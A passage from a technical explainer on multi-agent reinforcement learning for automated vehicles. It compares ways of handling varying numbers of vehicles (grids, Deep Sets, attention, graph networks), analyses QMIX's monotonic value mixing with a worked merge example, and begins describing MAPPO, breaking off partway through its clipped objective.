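A policy can also ignore all but the K nearest vehicles. *Topology Enhanced MARL* uses a limit of six. This keeps the input small however dense the traffic is, but the most important vehicle may not be among the nearest. Suppose six slow cars surround a CAV within 30 metres, and a seventh approaches in the left lane from 60 metres behind, travelling 15 m/s faster than the CAV. The seventh car will reach the CAV in four seconds, but the policy ignores it when deciding whether to move left.

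Huegle and colleagues describe a better list, in which each place has a fixed role. It holds 20 cars, with two ahead and two behind in the vehicle's own lane and in each of the two lanes on either side. This would include the fast car in the example, but not a car about to merge from one lane further away.

A grid replaces the list by dividing the surroundings into cells and recording what is in each, much like a picture from above, so the order of the vehicles no longer matters. Leurent and Mercat used 32 by 32 cells, each two metres square, with seven numbers per cell. That makes 7,168 inputs for an area 64 metres across, nearly all of them empty, while a list of 15 vehicles needs only 105. The grid leaves out vehicles beyond this area, and cars at different positions within a cell look the same. Halving the width of the cells would quadruple their number. Huegle and colleagues tried a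 grid with twice as many cells and got worse driving after the same number of training updates.

Leurent and Mercat compared a padded list, a grid and attention at a simulated four-way intersection. One learning car chose whether to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. The three networks had about the same number of weights, and each trained for 4,000 episodes with 120 random seeds. The car with the padded list drove fast and crashed often, as if it could not see the others. The car with the grid learned to brake, but waited until the intersection was completely clear. The car with attention slowed down when necessary, used gaps in the traffic and earned the highest reward.

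### Adding up the neighbours

A network can accept any number of neighbours if it processes each one with the same weights and then combines the results. The Deep Sets method that Huegle and colleagues used does this by addition:

Ψ = ρ(Σ_j φ(x_j))

Here x_j is the data about neighbour j, φ is a small network that turns it into a list of features, and ρ is another network that processes the total. Addition gives the same result in any order, and a new neighbour adds one more term without needing new weights. If there are no neighbours, the total is a list of zeros.

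Huegle and colleagues tested this with a single learning car that chose when to change lanes on a 1,000-metre, three-lane ring road. They trained each network on data with any number of neighbours and, separately, on data with at most six, with ten runs each. A higher score means the car stayed closer to its desired speed with fewer lane changes. A separate module blocked unsafe lane changes, so the scores do not measure safety.

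| Input | Any number: 30 cars | Any number: 90 cars | At most six: 30 cars | At most six: 90 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (Deep Sets) | 215.5 | 126.7 | 213.9 | 117.1 |
| List of 20 places | 201.6 | 121.2 | 187.3 | 113.4 |
| Grid | 203.2 | 123.9 | 179.6 | 106.6 |
| Recurrent network (Set2Set) | 165.0 | 110.0 | 150.1 | 103.6 |

The sum performed best throughout. With 30 cars on the road, training on at most six neighbours reduced its performance by less than 1%. This was a mild test because the sensors covered 160 metres of the ring, where there were only about five cars on average. With 90 cars on the road, about 14 were in view and performance fell by 7.6%, slightly more than the 6.4% drop for the list of 20 places. Set2Set also accepts any number of neighbours but came last in every column, so accepting more vehicles does not by itself make a network drive well among them.

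### Graph networks

A graph network represents vehicles as points and their interactions as links. In each round, every vehicle receives a message from each linked vehicle, combines the messages by adding or averaging them, and updates its own features. All links use the same weights, so vehicles can enter or leave the graph without changing the network. After two rounds, information about a braking lorry can reach a car two links away. *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses such a network so that a car's decision can depend on how the surrounding vehicles affect one another, which a plain sum over neighbours does not represent directly. The designer must choose which vehicles to link, and a missing link can hide an important interaction.

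Rahman and colleagues compared graph networks with padding in three games that do not involve driving. They trained a single learner in teams of up to three agents and tested it in teams of up to five, with agents entering and leaving. Their method, Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), also predicts the other agents' actions and estimates the value of each pair of actions.

| Game | Padded network | Plain graph network | GPL with Q-learning |
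|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 1.41 | 2.07 | 2.32 |
| Wolfpack (hunting in groups) | 20.57 | 8.88 | 36.36 |
| FortAttack (defending a fort) | −3.51 | 7.01 | 14.20 |

The plain graph network beat padding in two games but scored less than half as much in the third, Wolfpack. When Rahman and colleagues gave it predictions of the other agents' actions, its Wolfpack score rose to 30.87. In that game, information about teammates affected the score more than the ability to accept a list of any length.

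### Attention, with two neighbours and then three

Attention combines the neighbours with weights that depend on the situation. It computes a query q from the deciding vehicle's data, and a key k_i and a value v_i from the data of each neighbour i. All three are lists of numbers, and the weights that produce the keys and values are the same for every neighbour. Stacking the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V gives the formula

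output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key. For one deciding vehicle, this means

w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d_k) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d_k), output = Σ_i w_i v_i

The product q·k_i measures how well neighbour i's key matches the query. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Take keys of length 4, so that √d_k is 2, and let q = (2, 2, 0, 0). Neighbour 1 is a car about to cross the vehicle's path, and neighbour 2 is further away:

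| Neighbour | Key | Score q·k / 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (2, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 6) |

With only the first two vehicles present, the weights are e²/(e² + e) = 0.731 and e/(e² + e) = 0.269. The output is 0.731 × (10, 0) + 0.269 × (2, 4) = (7.85, 1.08).

When neighbour 3 arrives, the denominator becomes e² + e + 1, the weights become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the output becomes (7.14, 1.52). The output still has two numbers, so the next layer needs no change.

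The example also shows that irrelevant cars can draw weight away from relevant ones, which is a weakness. Adding one irrelevant car reduced the crossing car's weight from 73% to 67%. If all the other cars had a score of 0, the crossing car's weight would be 60% with five other cars and only 27% with 20. Training can counteract this by making the scores differ more, but training only in light traffic provides little signal for doing so.

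A weighted average also discards the number of neighbours. Three identical neighbours produce the same output as one, whereas a sum would triple. However, a sum over 20 neighbours may be larger than any that occurred in training. Leurent and Mercat include the deciding vehicle among the keys and values, which gives the network some information about the count because the vehicle's weight on itself falls as neighbours arrive. This also keeps the denominator from being zero on an empty road.

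In *PLATO*, Saleh Abadi and colleagues object that transformers, which are networks built from attention layers, usually receive inputs padded to a fixed length so that computers can process many examples at once. This padding brings back a maximum number of vehicles, but the restriction is weaker than in an ordinary network because a mask makes the network ignore the padding, and a designer can increase the length without adding or retraining any weights.

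### Credit for what happens after a vehicle leaves

Another way to avoid a changing list of agents during training is to give each vehicle its own episode, as Peng and colleagues did, and train one shared network on all their data. Each episode leaves out everything after the vehicle exits, which is correct if each vehicle maximises only its own return, but not if the vehicles are meant to maximise a team reward.

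Suppose a CAV moves aside in its last step before the exit. This lowers the team's reward by 0.4 immediately but raises it by 0.1 in each of the next 20 steps. With γ = 0.996, those gains total 1.93 when discounted to the first step after the exit. If training ignores rewards after the exit, the manoeuvre's return is −0.4 and the policy learns to avoid it. Including the value of the remaining traffic raises the return to −0.4 + 0.996 × 1.93 = 1.52, so the policy learns to repeat the manoeuvre.

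Cohen and colleagues call this the posthumous credit assignment problem because the agents in their games often die. An absorbing state solves it by keeping the departed agent in the calculation until the team's episode ends, but this requires the padding described above. Their method, MA-POCA (Multi-Agent Posthumous Credit Assignment), instead uses a central critic that takes as input whichever agents are present.

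The critic encodes each active agent's observation, passes the encodings through an attention layer, averages the outputs, and uses the average to estimate the team's future return. When an agent leaves, the estimate for the next step covers only the agents that remain. The training target for the departing agent's last action includes this estimate, so team rewards after the agent leaves still count towards that target.

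A second attention network estimates how much each agent contributed. For agent j, it receives the observations and actions of all the other agents, and j's observation but not j's action. It therefore predicts the team's average reward over the actions j might have taken. At the merge from the first section, suppose B yields and A has a 50% chance of going. The team's reward is 10 if A goes and 0 if A yields, so the average is 5. Going is therefore 5 better than average, and yielding is 5 worse.

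### What the MA-POCA experiments found

Cohen and colleagues compared MA-POCA with two existing methods in four games, with ten training runs each. COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients) also has a central critic and measures individual contributions, but here they padded its input with zeros for absent agents. PPO trained each agent from its own observations and episode.

In Dungeon Escape, five agents have to escape a locked room. One must run into a dragon, which removes both from the game and leaves a key for the others. PPO solved this about half the time, when an agent hit the dragon by accident. Its reward then declined as the agents learned to avoid the dragon. In Baton Pass, an agent collects an orb and presses a button that creates the next agent, which can collect the next orb. MA-POCA learned both games much faster than COMA and with less variation between runs. COMA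 did eventually find the best policy, so padding slowed learning but did not prevent it.

MA-POCA also learned slightly faster than COMA in the other two games, where the number of agents never changed. Some of its advantage therefore comes from attention itself, for instance because the critic does not have to learn that the order of the agents is irrelevant. PPO did worse in these games too, so its failures cannot all come from agents missing rewards that arrive after they exit. Cohen and colleagues attribute its worse results there to its lack of a central critic.

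### TANDEM: changing teams of firefighters

Another weakness of central critics is that they judge actions using information the agents will not have later. Saleh Abadi and colleagues address this in *TANDEM*, whose critic uses attention over one entry for each agent and each task. The critic makes two estimates of how good an action was, one from the full state and one from only what the agent can see. If both have the same sign, the policy learns from the restricted estimate. If the signs differ, it learns from a weighted average of the two, and the full-state estimate gets more weight the further apart they are. For example, if the full-state estimate is −2 with a weight of 0.76 and the restricted estimate is +1, the policy learns from −1.28.

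None of the tests involve driving. The only test with a changing team is a simulated wildfire on a three-by-three grid, where up to three firefighters leave when they run out of suppressant and return after a refill. Fires also start, spread and go out. Saleh Abadi and colleagues trained each method once and tested it in 100 new episodes. The next two sections cover QMIX, MAPPO and MADDPG.

| Setting | TANDEM | COMA | MAPPO | MADDPG | QMIX |
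|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 48.0 | 19.7 | 42.4 | −13.4 | −23.8 |
| Open | 290.1 | 284.5 | 251.5 | 181.8 | −60.0 |
| More open (fires start and spread at higher rates) | 306.6 | 290.5 | 315.3 | 202.5 | −60.0 |

MAPPO's lead in the last row is not statistically significant. A score of −60 means every fire burned out. QMIX was still choosing about half its training actions at random when training ended, so its scores may reflect the training schedule more than the algorithm.

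These results are weak evidence that a changing team needs an attention critic. COMA had the same kind of attention critic as TANDEM in this comparison, which may be why it came close to TANDEM in the open setting. But MAPPO, with an ordinary critic, had the highest average in the more open setting. With at most three agents, a fixed-size input needs little padding. The team was also never larger in testing than in training, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with larger teams than it was trained on.

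*PLATO* uses networks that accept any number of agents and fires, but it tested them on unfamiliar maps with the same team of firefighters. After training on a two-by-three grid, PLATO scored 13.7 on a four-by-four grid in the most demanding setting, while DICG, a method that uses padding, scored 48.7. But after training on a three-by-three grid, PLATO had the highest scores on a five-by-five grid in all the settings where fires spread or firefighters left.

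### From three controlled vehicles to five

*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, July 2026) increased the number of controlled vehicles after training. It proposes a method called MAPS, which handles the number of vehicles differently in each of the three places.

- **Policy:** Each vehicle receives its own position and velocity (four numbers) and a plan of four more numbers. It receives nothing about the other vehicles, so its input never grows. Once a second, it raises or lowers its target speed by 5 m/s.
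- **Central planner:** One network takes in the positions and velocities of all the vehicles and sends everyone the same plan. It has five slots and pads the empty ones with zeros.
- **Reward:** The planner's reward is the lowest reward of any active vehicle. In an ordinary step that is −5, whether one vehicle is active or five. A collision gives −300. With an average, the same collision would count as −103 among three vehicles and −64 among five.

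The planner is not a critic, because the vehicles still need it after training. Its limit of five therefore applies on the road too.

In the main test, three controlled vehicles and two that kept a constant speed crossed an intersection in 72 configurations. MAPS had no collisions in 100 episodes, and its vehicles took 7.8 seconds on average. A version of MADDPG had 35 collisions and averaged 12.7 seconds, and a version of QMIX had 31 collisions and averaged 13.2 seconds.

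Lifshits and colleagues trained the policy first with one controlled vehicle and then with three. They then tested it with five, without retraining. It succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes, and the other six ended in collisions. With 100 episodes, the true success rate could plausibly be from 88% to 97%. This range does not include variation between training runs, because they trained with only one random seed. They did not report the same transfer for the two rival methods.

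The reason the transfer worked is unclear. Lifshits and colleagues credit the plan, the shared policy and the use of the lowest reward. But if the last two slots contained only zeros during training, the planner never learned to use them, because the training update for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input. The weights for those slots would have kept their random starting values. Another of their tests suggests that the vehicles can manage with a poor plan. When the plan was replaced with random numbers, the average reward fell from 56.6 to 25.7 but stayed positive. Replacing it with zeros lowered the reward to −304.7, so a vehicle that loses its radio link needs a better fallback than zeros.

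Replacing the lowest reward with the average reduced MAPS's success rate to 80%, but MAPS also reached only 80% with the lowest reward when it trained in one phase instead of adding vehicles gradually. The choice of reward may therefore matter less than the first result suggests.

All the vehicles in these tests were present from the start, so the number could only fall during an episode. The planner's padded list has no slot for a sixth vehicle. Lifshits and colleagues suggest replacing the list with attention or another method that accepts any number of vehicles. That would remove the limit, but how well the plan works for larger fleets would still be unknown.

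## How does QMIX divide a team's value among vehicles?

A team that shares one reward needs only one Q-function, but finding the best joint action for eight CAVs means comparing about 43 million combinations. *QMIX* (2018) introduced a Q-function whose structure avoids this search. Each vehicle compares only its own nine actions, and the separate choices together form the joint action with the highest estimated value. The structure assumes that the ranking of a vehicle's actions does not depend on what the others do at the same moment, which is not true in the merge from the first section.

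### From each vehicle's values to the team's

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the full method. It estimates the value of a joint action in three steps:

1. Each vehicle's Q-network takes in the current observation and the vehicle's last action, combines them with a memory of earlier steps, and outputs one value per action. The vehicles can share one network.
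2. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network, turns the global state into the weights of a mixing network.
3. The mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one number, Q_tot, which estimates the team's return.

If the list q contains the values of the chosen actions, the mixing network computes

Q_tot = w₂ · ELU(W₁q + b₁) + b₂

The function ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and squeezes negative ones into the range from −1 to 0. The hypernetwork takes the absolute value of every weight in W₁ and w₂, so none of them is negative, while b₁ and b₂ can have either sign. Raising one vehicle's value therefore never lowers the team's value:

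∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every vehicle i

This monotonicity condition lets the vehicles choose separately. In any joint action, switching one vehicle to the action it values most either raises Q_tot or leaves it the same. Switching the other vehicles in turn leads to the joint action in which every vehicle takes the action it values most. Because this holds from any starting joint action, none can have a higher Q_tot than the one reached this way.

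The state enters through the hypernetwork because passing it directly into the mixing network would restrict how Q_tot could depend on it too much. The mixing network's weights are non-negative, so Q_tot could never fall as a number in the state rose, even if that number were the length of a queue.

Training minimises the squared difference between Q_tot and a target:

L = (r + γ max Q_tot(next step) − Q_tot)²

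The team's maximum value takes little computation to find because it combines each vehicle's highest value. A second copy of the networks computes the target, and is updated only occasionally so that the target does not shift at every step.

Suppose that in some state the mixing network reduces to Q_tot = 2Q_A + 0.5Q_B + 1, and that the chosen actions have values Q_A = 3 and Q_B = 2. Then Q_tot is 8. If the reward is 0.6, the best value at the next step is 7.8 and γ is 0.996, the target is 8.37. The estimate was 0.37 too low, so the update raises both vehicles' values, and the gradient for A's value is four times as large as the gradient for B's. The mixing weights determine how much credit each vehicle gets. Only Q_tot has to match the rewards, so the individual values are not returns.

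After training, the vehicles need only their own Q-networks.

### Adding the values instead

An older method, value decomposition networks (VDN), sets Q_tot equal to the sum of the vehicles' values. A sum is also monotonic, so the vehicles can choose their actions separately. But in a sum, switching one vehicle's action changes the total by the same amount whatever the others do.

Rashid and colleagues use a game with two decisions to show how adding agents' values can fail. First, agent 1 chooses between a safe game that always pays 7 and a joint game. In the joint game, the team gets 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. VDN valued the 8 at only 6.51, because a sum cannot make two B's worth much more than twice one B, so it chose the safe game. QMIX learned the correct values, chose the joint game, and earned 8.

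The joint game suits QMIX because B is better than A whatever the other agent does, and only the size of the advantage varies. Rashid and colleagues also compared the methods in 14 battle scenarios from the computer game StarCraft II, where QMIX won more often on average than VDN and than agents that each learned alone.

### The merge breaks the condition

At the merge, the ranking of one vehicle's actions also depends on what the other does. If ramp vehicle B yields, main-road vehicle A should go, because 10 is more than 0. If B goes, A should yield, because 8 is more than −100. A monotonic mixture must rank A's actions the same way in both cases, so it cannot reproduce the table.

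It can only come as close as possible. Suppose training samples all four joint actions equally often. These are the values with the smallest total squared error:

| Joint action (A, B) | True payoff | Best sum | Best monotonic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Go | −100 | −70.5 | −100 |
| Go, Yield | 10 | −19.5 | 6 |
| Yield, Go | 8 | −21.5 | 6 |
| Yield, Yield | 0 | 29.5 | 6 |
| Total squared error | | 3,481 | 56 |

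The monotonic mixture gives each of the three collision-free outcomes their average, 6. Although these scores are tied, each vehicle's own value for Yield is higher than its value for Go. When B goes, Yield scores 106 more than Go for A, which is possible only if A's own value for Yield is higher. The same holds for B, so both vehicles yield and the team gets 0 instead of 10.

A monotonic mixture that made A go and B yield would have to assign (Yield, Go) a value no higher than that of a crash. The squared error is smallest when both outcomes are valued at −46, which gives a total of 5,832. Minimising squared error therefore leads to the mixture that misidentifies the best action, and more training or a larger network would not help.

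*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) reports the same failure in a game with three actions per agent, where the best monotonic mixture assigns the best joint action a value of −12 instead of 8. QMIX also did not learn to hunt successfully in a game with eight agents, where the team loses 2 points when an agent attacks prey alone.

The network that QMIX uses is more limited than the table suggests. With ELU, even a wide mixing network cannot approximate every monotonic function, contrary to what Rashid and colleagues state. ELU's slope never decreases as its input grows, and the mixing weights are non-negative, so switching A to its higher-valued action must add at least as much to Q_tot when B also takes its higher-valued action as when B does not. In the monotonic column, A's switch to Yield adds 106 when B goes and nothing when B yields, so the ELU network cannot produce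 that column. Its best fit is the same as the sum's, and both vehicles still yield.

This also excludes some monotonic situations. Suppose either of two CAVs can open a gap for a merging car, and the team earns 1 if at least one does. Opening a gap never lowers the payoff, but a second gap adds nothing, so the ELU network cannot represent the payoffs exactly.

### How often the vehicles try each joint action

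In real training, each joint action counts in proportion to how often the vehicles took it, rather than equally, as Rashid and colleagues point out in *Weighted QMIX*. Each vehicle usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random.

Suppose A and B already follow the best convention, with A going and B yielding, and ε is 5%, so each departs from the convention in 2.5% of decisions. The best-fitting monotonic mixture still makes both yield. Its average squared error is 2.4, compared with 7.1 for the best mixture that preserves the convention. The best fit preserves the convention only when ε is below about 1.7%.

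The simpler mixtures do better here. The best sum and the best fit of the ELU network both preserve the convention at ε = 5%, because they cannot produce the more accurate mixture that leads to the wrong action. Training also takes small steps from its starting point, so the result depends on what the vehicles tried earlier as well as on which fit is best.

### Memory and the length of a decision

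The merge table treats several seconds of driving as a single choice. With ten decisions per second, B can slow slightly, see whether A accelerates, and then decide. B's Q-network has a memory, so it can assign a high value to Go after seeing A brake and a low one after seeing A speed up. The monotonicity condition restricts only how actions at the same step depend on one another, so it is more of a problem when vehicles commit to a manoeuvre for several seconds than when they decide often and can see one another.

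Memory cannot replace information that a vehicle never receives. If a wall hides A from B, B's values are the same whether or not A is there. The mixing network receives information about A during training, but it can only change how much B's values affect the team's value, not reverse their order. Rashid and colleagues note that QMIX may therefore be unable to represent the true Q-function under partial observation, even when a monotonic mixture would work with full information.

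The theory behind QMIX uses the agents' histories, but the software gives the mixing network the true state. In *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved that this mismatch introduces no additional bias in QMIX, because the state cannot affect which action an agent prefers. In their experiments, replacing the state with constant or random numbers sometimes worked as well or better. Access to the full traffic state during training may therefore contribute less to QMIX's results than its design suggests.

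### Attempts to relax the condition

*Weighted QMIX* keeps the monotonic mixture but fits it more closely to some joint actions than to others. One version gives full weight to the joint action that seems best and a smaller weight α to the rest. Another gives full weight to any joint action whose value the mixture underestimates. A second network, which doesn't have to be monotonic, estimates the true joint values used in the training targets. Both versions solved the hunting game. On one StarCraft map, they did worse than QMIX until Rashid and colleagues changed the second network.

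Rashid and colleagues state a theorem that the weighted fit identifies the best joint action when α is small enough. At the merge, however, the best joint action, (Go, Yield), only ties with (Yield, Yield). The fit with the lowest weighted error, about 100α, gives both a score of 10/(1 + α). Making (Go, Yield) the only winner would raise the error to 5,832α, so the best fit keeps the tie however small α is. The unrestricted network could break the tie, but the vehicles do not have it on the road, and their own values still favour Yield. Marchesini and colleagues point out that the theorem also assumes every agent sees the full state. *ReMIX* (2023) derives the weights mathematically instead of choosing them by a rule of thumb, but it keeps the monotonic mixture.

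QPLEX changes the structure instead. In theory it can represent any table of joint values in which the agents' separate best choices form the best joint action. Marchesini and colleagues show that the usual software does not achieve this, because it uses the state where the theory requires histories. QPLEX also failed in the hunting game.

The most direct change is to allow negative weights. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this and argues that agents will still learn values that lead them to choose the best joint action, as long as they explore only a little. In one of its games, two agents get 12 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX got 0, while the unrestricted version got 12. The unrestricted version also won more often than QMIX on several StarCraft and simulated football tasks, though there it also used a different training target and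 a bonus for exploring new states.

Their experiments are better evidence than their proof. According to the proof, solutions with zero error but the wrong preferred actions are unstable, so learning moves away from them. But the loss is an average of squared errors, so any point where it equals zero is a minimum, and following the gradient does not lead away from it. The proof also assumes that some agent can always improve a suboptimal joint action by changing its own choice. This fails at the merge, where (Yield, Go) is suboptimal and earns 8, but a change by either vehicle alone leads to 0 or −100.

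A designer can also keep a central network running while the vehicles drive. In *Mix Q-learning for Lane Changing* (Bi, He and Sun, 2024), each vehicle first selects actions with its own Q-network, and a global Q-network then decides between them. At the merge, such a network could compare the joint actions directly, but the vehicles need a working radio link, which QMIX does not require after training.

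### Eight vehicles at an intersection

In 2022, Guo and colleagues applied QMIX to an intersection without traffic lights. Four roads meet there, each with one lane for going straight and one for turning left. The method controls one CAV in each of the eight lanes. When a controlled CAV leaves the intersection, control passes to the vehicle behind it, so the mixing network can have a fixed size.

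Ten times a second, each CAV chooses one of seven accelerations between −3.5 and 3.5 m/s². It observes only its own position and speed, so the Q-network cannot respond to a car on the crossing road. A separate rule forces a vehicle to brake when it gets too close to another. Otherwise, the CAVs must avoid one another through learned timing, such as when to arrive from a given lane.

Guo and colleagues changed several details of training. They combined rewards over several steps in the target, limited the reward per step to between −5 and 10, and used different initial weights and a different optimisation method. They compared this version with the original QMIX and with PPO, training each with three random seeds at 150 vehicles per hour per lane. They then retrained their version at twice that traffic level:

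| Method | Vehicles per hour per lane | Speed (m/s) | Fuel (ml/s) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 150 | 10.48 | 2.27 | 4 |
| Original QMIX | 150 | 11.32 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Modified QMIX | 150 | 13.52 | 2.06 | 0 |
| Modified QMIX | 300 | 12.61 | 1.82 | 4 |

The training details mattered more than the choice between QMIX and PPO. They raised speed by 2.2 m/s, while the original QMIX was only 0.84 m/s faster than PPO. The original QMIX did not converge, and its reward varied widely between runs.

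The collision counts are weak evidence. Guo and colleagues selected the model with the highest reward and the fewest crashes during training, and reported its results for one 20-second episode. At the lower traffic level, the road was sometimes empty and sometimes held only controlled CAVs, so they encountered little human-driven traffic.

### Forming platoons in mixed traffic

*Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (Mu, Zhang and Park, 2026) uses QMIX to help connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) find one another. A CAV can follow another CAV at a gap of 1.0 second because it receives the leader's acceleration by radio, but it stays 1.5 seconds behind a human driver. When CAVs are rare, they seldom end up one behind another by chance.

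Once a second, each CAV chooses to move left, move right or stay in its lane. Its Q-network receives two kinds of input:

- A grid covers three lanes from 40 metres behind the CAV to 80 metres ahead, in cells 5 metres long. Six numbers per cell describe any vehicle there, including its relative speed, its type and whether it is changing lanes.
- Twelve numbers summarise V2X data about traffic between 80 and 300 metres ahead, with four for each lane.

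A convolutional network processes the first input, applying the same weights at every position in the grid. A separate controller steers the car through the lane change.

The team reward favours speed, the share of CAVs in platoons and, most strongly, the share that have stayed in one for at least three seconds. It penalises collisions, short times to collision and lane changes, with an extra penalty for leaving a platoon. All terms except the collision penalty are averages over the CAVs.

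Mu and colleagues report that training was prone to collapse late, with the estimate of the joint value deteriorating after a period of stable learning. They fixed this with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range. They applied it to the output of the convolutional network and to the combined features before the network's memory. They say this keeps the values entering the mixing network at a manageable size.

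They trained with CAVs making up 17%, 25% or 33% of traffic and tested at three other shares, with 100 episodes each. They compared the method with two rules. MOBIL changes lanes to gain speed, with some regard for the drivers behind. Greedy does so only if MOBIL approves and the change also brings the CAV closer to another connected vehicle. The other two comparisons were QMIX with a list of the six nearest vehicles instead of a grid, and VDN with the grid. The table shows the percentage of CAVs in platoons:

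| CAV share | MOBIL | Greedy | QMIX, list | VDN, grid | QMIX, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (3 CAVs) | 10 | 28 | 34 | 35 | 35 |
| 37.5% (9 CAVs) | 52 | 69 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| 50% (12 CAVs) | 70 | 79 | 87 | 87 | 89 |

The gain of up to 25% over the strongest rule occurs at the lowest share of CAVs, where the percentage of CAVs in a platoon rises from 28% to 35%. With three CAVs on the road, that is an average of 0.2 more CAVs in a platoon. The relative gain shrinks to 13% when half the vehicles are CAVs. Estimated road capacity is only 0.2% higher than with Greedy at the lowest share and 1.3% higher at the highest, and the CAVs change lanes about four to six times as often.

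The three learning methods perform almost equally well by the end of training, so neither the grid nor the mixing network explains their advantage over the rules. However, the grid version of QMIX learned faster. It put more than 70% of CAVs in platoons after about 100 training episodes, while VDN needed about 400 episodes to reach 65% and QMIX with a list needed about 900.

None of the learning methods had a collision, but three hand-written checks help explain their results. The first blocks a lane change if the time-to-collision with a vehicle in the target lane is 2.5 seconds or less. The second stops two CAVs from moving into the same gap by giving priority to the one further ahead. The third blocks lane changes that would neither help form a platoon nor noticeably improve speed or spacing. Two CAVs competing for one gap face the same problem as the vehicles at the merge, since each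 should go only if the other does not. The second check resolves that conflict, so the experiment does not show that QMIX can resolve it.

### The mixing network when vehicles enter or leave

Mu and colleagues present the grid as a solution to QMIX's dependence on a fixed number of agents. The grid solves this for each vehicle's own network by keeping its input the same size, but the matrix W₁ in the mixing network still has one column of weights per CAV. They acknowledge that the standard mixing network is tied to a fixed number of agents, yet they replace only the input and describe no padding or mask for the mixing network. QMIX with a list instead of the grid trained on the same varying CAV shares, so the grid cannot be what made that training possible.

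Driving with 12 CAVs after training with fewer is easier to explain, because the vehicles use the mixing network only during training. The test also excludes the hardest case, in which vehicles enter or leave during an episode. Exactly 24 vehicles drive for 80 seconds on a three-kilometre road, and the number of CAVs changes only between episodes.

The simplest remedy is to size the mixing network for a maximum number of CAVs and set the value of each absent CAV to zero so that it does not affect Q_tot. A designer could avoid the maximum by using one shared network to produce each CAV's column from that CAV's own data.

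VDN needs no such remedy, because a sum can have any number of terms, but it has a different problem when the reward is an average. Suppose the team's return is about 40 however many CAVs are present. The CAVs' values must then average 10 if there are four of them and 5 if there are eight. If a CAV's observations don't reveal how many others are present, its value estimate cannot adjust to the number. QMIX's hypernetwork takes the global state as input, so it can halve the weights when the number doubles. This could give QMIX an advantage over VDN on a road with inflow and outflow, where the number changes within an episode, but Mu and colleagues did not test this in their experiments.

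## How do MAPPO and MADDPG train vehicles with a central critic?

In MAPPO and MADDPG, each vehicle has a policy network, called the actor, that chooses its actions directly. These methods therefore don't need QMIX's restriction on the team's Q-function, which ensures that each vehicle can find its own best action. A central critic guides the actor during training but is not needed on the road.

### Why the actor needs a critic

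An actor can also learn from returns alone. The vehicles drive, and the algorithm adds up the rewards and makes actions that preceded a high return more likely. As Donatus and colleagues explain, this method has no systematic error but a lot of noise. In traffic, much of the noise comes from the other vehicles, whose actions also affect the return.

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, the paper that introduced MADDPG, show how quickly this gets worse. Suppose a gap opens only if all N vehicles yield, each yields with probability one half, and the team earns 1 for the gap and otherwise 0. An attempt teaches the vehicles something only if all of them happen to yield. That is one attempt in four with two vehicles and one in 256 with eight. (Lowe and colleagues state the result for agents that earn 1 whenever they all choose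 the same action. In that game the true gradient at one half is zero, so the result needs a reward for only one of the two unanimous choices.)

A critic reduces the noise by providing a standard of comparison. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. With a critic that estimates V, the algorithm can estimate the advantage from a single step:

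δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

### MAPPO: the advantage estimate

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, describe MAPPO, or multi-agent proximal policy optimisation. The actor π(a | o) gives a probability for each action, based on the vehicle's own observation. The critic V(s) estimates the team's return from the state. All vehicles can share one actor and one critic. Training repeats four steps:

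1. The vehicles drive with the current policy, and the algorithm records a batch of data.
2. The algorithm uses the critic to calculate an advantage for every action in the batch.
3. It updates the actor and the critic several times on the same batch.
4. It discards the batch, and the vehicles drive again with the new policy.

For the second step, MAPPO combines the one-step estimates into the generalised advantage estimate:

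Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later steps. Suppose a CAV brakes to let another vehicle in. Its reward for that step is only 0.2, and the critic's estimate falls from 10 to 9.5. With γ = 0.99, the one-step advantage δ is 0.2 + 0.99 × 9.5 − 10 = −0.395. At the next step the merge succeeds, the reward is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 11, so δ is 0.9 + 0.99 × 11 − 9.5 = 2.29.

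With λ = 0, the advantage is just the first number, −0.395, so braking becomes less likely. With λ = 0.95, and if nothing unexpected follows, the advantage is −0.395 + 0.9405 × 2.29 = 1.76, so braking becomes more likely. With a higher λ, the estimate depends more on actual rewards and less on the critic, which brings back some of the noise.

### MAPPO: the clipped objective

In the third step, the actor could change too much in response to one batch. MAPPO limits this with the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities. It maximises the average of

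min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearest end of that range.

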